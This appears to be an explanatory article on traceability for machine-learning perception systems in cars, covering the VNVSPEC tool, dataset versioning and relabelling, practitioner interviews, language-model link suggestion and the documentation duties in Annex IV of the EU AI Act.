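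VNVSPEC also checks the wording of requirements. To test this check, Arief and colleagues put four kinds of defect into each of the 36 requirements and counted how often the program raised an additional warning.

| Defect added | Detected |
|---|---|
| An escape clause ("where possible and as appropriate") | 36 of 36 |
| Acceptance criteria removed | 36 of 36 |
| Vague terms ("fast and user-friendly") | 17 of 36 |
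| A second "shall" clause | 0 of 36 |

Many of the missed vague terms were in requirements that already had a warning of the same kind. The problem in the last row is more serious for tracing. If a requirement reads "The detector shall find 95% of people at dusk and shall place them within half a metre", a team can link it to a test of only the first condition and record a pass for both.

Arief and colleagues acknowledge that a well-worded requirement can still be wrong. In their own example, a service that diagnoses images must give no diagnosis if image quality is outside the permitted range. From this they derive a requirement to reject blurred images, which is met if the service rejects 100% of a blurred test set. A service that rejected every image would pass. So would one that rejected blurred images but accepted sharp ones that were far too dark, and their program, VNVSPEC, would still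 count the original requirement as covered. They evaluated VNVSPEC on their own specification with defects they chose themselves, and they point out that this does not show whether it finds more faults than a team's existing process or saves time in an audit.

### A requirement's identifier in a test

VNVSPEC can create links automatically by searching a project's files for requirement identifiers. It searches test names, the markers developers attach to tests, and comments, and records each reference it finds as a "verifies" link. It matches whole identifiers, so a search for REQ-1 won't match REQ-12, but it doesn't interpret the surrounding text. By this description, the comment "REQ-12 is not tested here" would create a link recording that the file verifies REQ-12.

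A deliberate marker is better evidence of what the developer meant, but it doesn't show that the test checks the requirement. To measure the program's speed, Arief and colleagues ran 400 empty tests, each marked with a different requirement. Empty tests always pass, so the program collected evidence for 400 requirements that no one had checked. This was harmless in a speed test, but it would look like complete coverage in a safety record.

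An auditor can check whether a test can fail by running it on something that should fail. In the invented retraining example, the original detector missed 12% of people in dark clothes at dusk. If the test for the 5% limit passes with that detector, it doesn't verify the requirement, even if it is marked as doing so. This check takes one extra run and requires the team to have kept the old model.

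### Why a graph without loops needs versions

VNVSPEC rejects any link that would close a loop. Otherwise a requirement could be part of the evidence for itself, and the program could not compute verdicts from the tests upward. ESR Labs' tracing tool, dox_trace, also forbids loops, and a cyclic reference causes an error that stops the software build.

Developing a learned component, however, is iterative. A test at dusk fails, so the team writes a requirement, collects images for it, retrains the detector and runs the test again. If the record contains only one item each for "dusk test", "dataset" and "detector", these steps form a loop and the program rejects it. A developer in a hurry might remove the error by deleting the link from the requirement to the failed test, but the requirement would then lose its backward link.

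With versions there is no loop:

1. The test of model 7 fails.
2. The failure leads to a new requirement.
3. The requirement leads to dataset 4.
4. The team trains model 8 on dataset 4.
5. The test of model 8 produces a new result.

Each item depends only on earlier ones. Teams that keep their specification and code in the same repository, as VNVSPEC intends, get a fixed version of both with every saved change. Datasets are often too large to store there, so the team can instead record a checksum, a short value calculated from the files. In practice, the checksum changes whenever someone alters an image or a label.

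### A dataset with new labels

Suppose the team discovers that its annotators overlooked some people in dark clothes. It corrects the labels, and dataset 3 becomes dataset 4 with no new images. Every link that relied on the old labels is now suspect, meaning that someone has to confirm it again. The record that the team trained model 7 on dataset 3 is still true, but model 7 may no longer meet its requirements.

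| Link | If test labels changed | If training labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset requirement to dataset | Suspect: check a sample of the new labels and recount the people | Suspect: the same checks |
| Dataset to model | Unaffected | Suspect: retrain the model, or justify keeping it |
| Model to test result | Suspect: recalculate the result | Valid for model 7; a retrained model needs every test again |
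| Test result to requirement | Suspect: compare the new miss rate with the limit | Suspect for a retrained model |
| Requirement to suspected cause | Suspect if the team inferred the cause from the old results | Suspect: repeat the retraining experiment |
| Requirement to the vehicle's stopping distance | Unaffected | Unaffected |

If only the test labels changed and the team kept the detector's output for each image, it can recalculate the miss rate without rerunning the detector. The correction can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the test contained 1,000 labelled people in dark clothes at dusk, and model 7 missed 40 of them, or 4%. The corrected labels add 30 people, of whom the model had missed 20. It has now missed 60 of 1,030, or 5.8%, so the same model fails the 5% limit. The 10 added people it did find had previously counted as false alarms, so the team also has to recalculate the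 false-alarm rate.

New training labels create more work. After retraining, the team has to repeat the daytime tests as well as those at dusk, and reset any threshold it chose using the old model. It also has to re-examine the suspected cause. If the annotators skipped people in dark clothes, the detector may have had enough images of them all along but too few labels.

Software can list what a change might affect. Essam and colleagues do it by counting steps through the graph:

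$$\text{Impact}(v,h) = \{\, u \in V \mid \text{dist}(v,u) \le h \,\}$$

This is the set of all items $u$ at most $h$ links away from the changed item $v$. The model is one link from the dataset, the test result is two, the requirement is three and the claim in the safety case is four, so a search from the dataset with $h = 2$ would stop before it reached the requirement. A search with no limit would also flag the stopping distance, and a person would have to rule it out.

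A narrower list requires a record of which images went into which model. Without one, the team has to treat every model trained on dataset 3 as suspect, even if some were trained without the corrected images. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that existing systems either record the history in detail but can't guarantee that nobody has altered it, or protect their logs from alteration but leave out what happened to individual samples.

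### What practitioners say about links to data and models

These checks assume that someone created the links. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies about how they write requirements for systems that detect a car's surroundings. They held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. Seven of the 19 people raised traceability, and about nine in ten talked about breaking requirements into smaller ones, the step where many of the missing links originate.

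One interviewee described the problem as a series of translations. An engineer can work out from the function roughly how accurate the system has to be. The developers then have to translate this into how accurate the data must be, and someone else has to translate that into how precisely annotators must draw their boxes. At each step, the interviewee said, "it is easy for things to get lost". Another interviewee doubted that a single set of data requirements could cover the enormous range of inputs.

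The effect of data on performance is also hard to predict. An interviewee who works on image quality can set measurable limits on sharpness, but found that changing sharpness does not proportionally change what a network detects. Another warned that small errors in the data can make a whole system fail instead of slightly lowering its performance. In that case, a link from annotation precision to the detection rate may be correct without showing how much precision is enough.

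Tracing back from a failure is no easier. One interviewee said that when a car misses an overall performance target, each module may work as specified and the fault may lie in how they combine. There is also more to trace, because interviewees wanted links to training data, models and driving scenarios as well as the usual links between requirements, safety goals and code. Habibullah and colleagues believe part of the problem is that the people who build the networks are often data scientists without a background in software engineering.

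The study is better evidence of why links go missing than of how often they do. It recruited through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts. Seven of the 19 participants mentioned trouble with links, but the questions were open-ended, so the other twelve may have had it too. The study also predates ISO/PAS 8800.

### Links that AI predicts

An AI system might suggest links if people struggle to keep them up to date. Essam and colleagues tested this on 535 artifacts from six automotive subsystems, including emergency braking and battery management. The artifacts were 83 system requirements, 128 software requirements, 124 components and 200 test specifications, and people had recorded the correct links beforehand. The system first compares the meaning of the descriptions and picks about ten candidates for each requirement. A language model then assesses whether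 each candidate belongs, for example by checking whether a component fulfils the requirement's purpose and whether anything contradicts the link. It gives a confidence level and a written justification.

Precision and recall here count links instead of detected objects, and F1 combines the two in one figure.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
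| Comparing meaning only | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Language model only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Both stages | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The full system did worst on the links from software requirements to tests. Its precision of 0.86 and F1 of 0.71 imply that it found only about 60% of the real links. Essam and colleagues attribute this to a difference in vocabulary, because requirements describe functions and tests describe behaviour. The sample may be small, since the system would get the same scores if there were 10 real links and it suggested 7, of which 6 were correct.

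They also claim that an overall recall of 0.69 satisfies ISO 26262, which they describe as requiring complete traceability. That is hard to accept when the system misses 31% of the links.

Missing links are harder for an auditor to catch than wrong ones, because a reviewer can reject a wrong link on seeing it, but a missing link never appears in the list for review. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the confidence a link needed before the system created it. At a threshold of 0.7, 78% of the links were correct and the system found 82% of the real ones, leaving people an average of 23 links per subsystem to check. At 0.9, 98% of the links were correct and people had none to check, but the system found only 34% of the real ones. Even with no threshold, it missed 10%. The search for gaps would help only if a requirement had no links, so it would not reveal the missing test if a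 requirement had three tests and the system found only two.

A completeness figure can depend heavily on what the program looks for. The system reported that 100% of the paths through the graph were complete when its detection of contradictory links was switched off, but 34% when every control was switched on. The graph had almost the same number of links in both cases, with an average of 66 in the first and 64 in the second.

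None of the 535 artifacts was a dataset or a trained model, so the experiment doesn't cover the links that the Swedish practitioners found hardest to maintain. The written justifications could also mislead an auditor, because they appear where a recorded reason would go, but a language model wrote them afterwards from two descriptions. An auditor can't learn from them why an engineer chose 5%.

It would be better to record links when the work happens. Tools that use AI to write tests are well placed to do this because they start from the requirement. But *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey of such tools, reports that the fully generative ones produce no record of which requirement each test came from.

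### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

Some of this record-keeping is becoming a legal duty in the European Union, though mostly outside cars. Annex IV of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk AI system has to draw up. It includes:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions;
- the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions;
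- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the test data, the metrics and why they are appropriate, and dated and signed test reports;
- the risk management system, and changes to the AI system during its lifetime.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including versions and reasons, but it doesn't require a link between each requirement and its test. Arief and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the match when they write that the Act requires documentation with exactly the structure that VNVSPEC produces, from requirement to evidence. VNVSPEC can create an outline of the documentation and show which clauses a specification refers to, but these references don't prove compliance, just as an identifier in a comment doesn't prove that a requirement was tested.

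An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment or road traffic control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Neither date makes Annex IV binding on the maker of a pedestrian detector for an ordinary car. Cars fall mainly under the type-approval laws, which require an authority to certify a model before the maker can sell it. The few articles of the Act that apply directly to cars oblige the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. Until such rules exist, an auditor who wants an Annex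 IV file for a car's detector has to rely on the carmaker's contract with its supplier.
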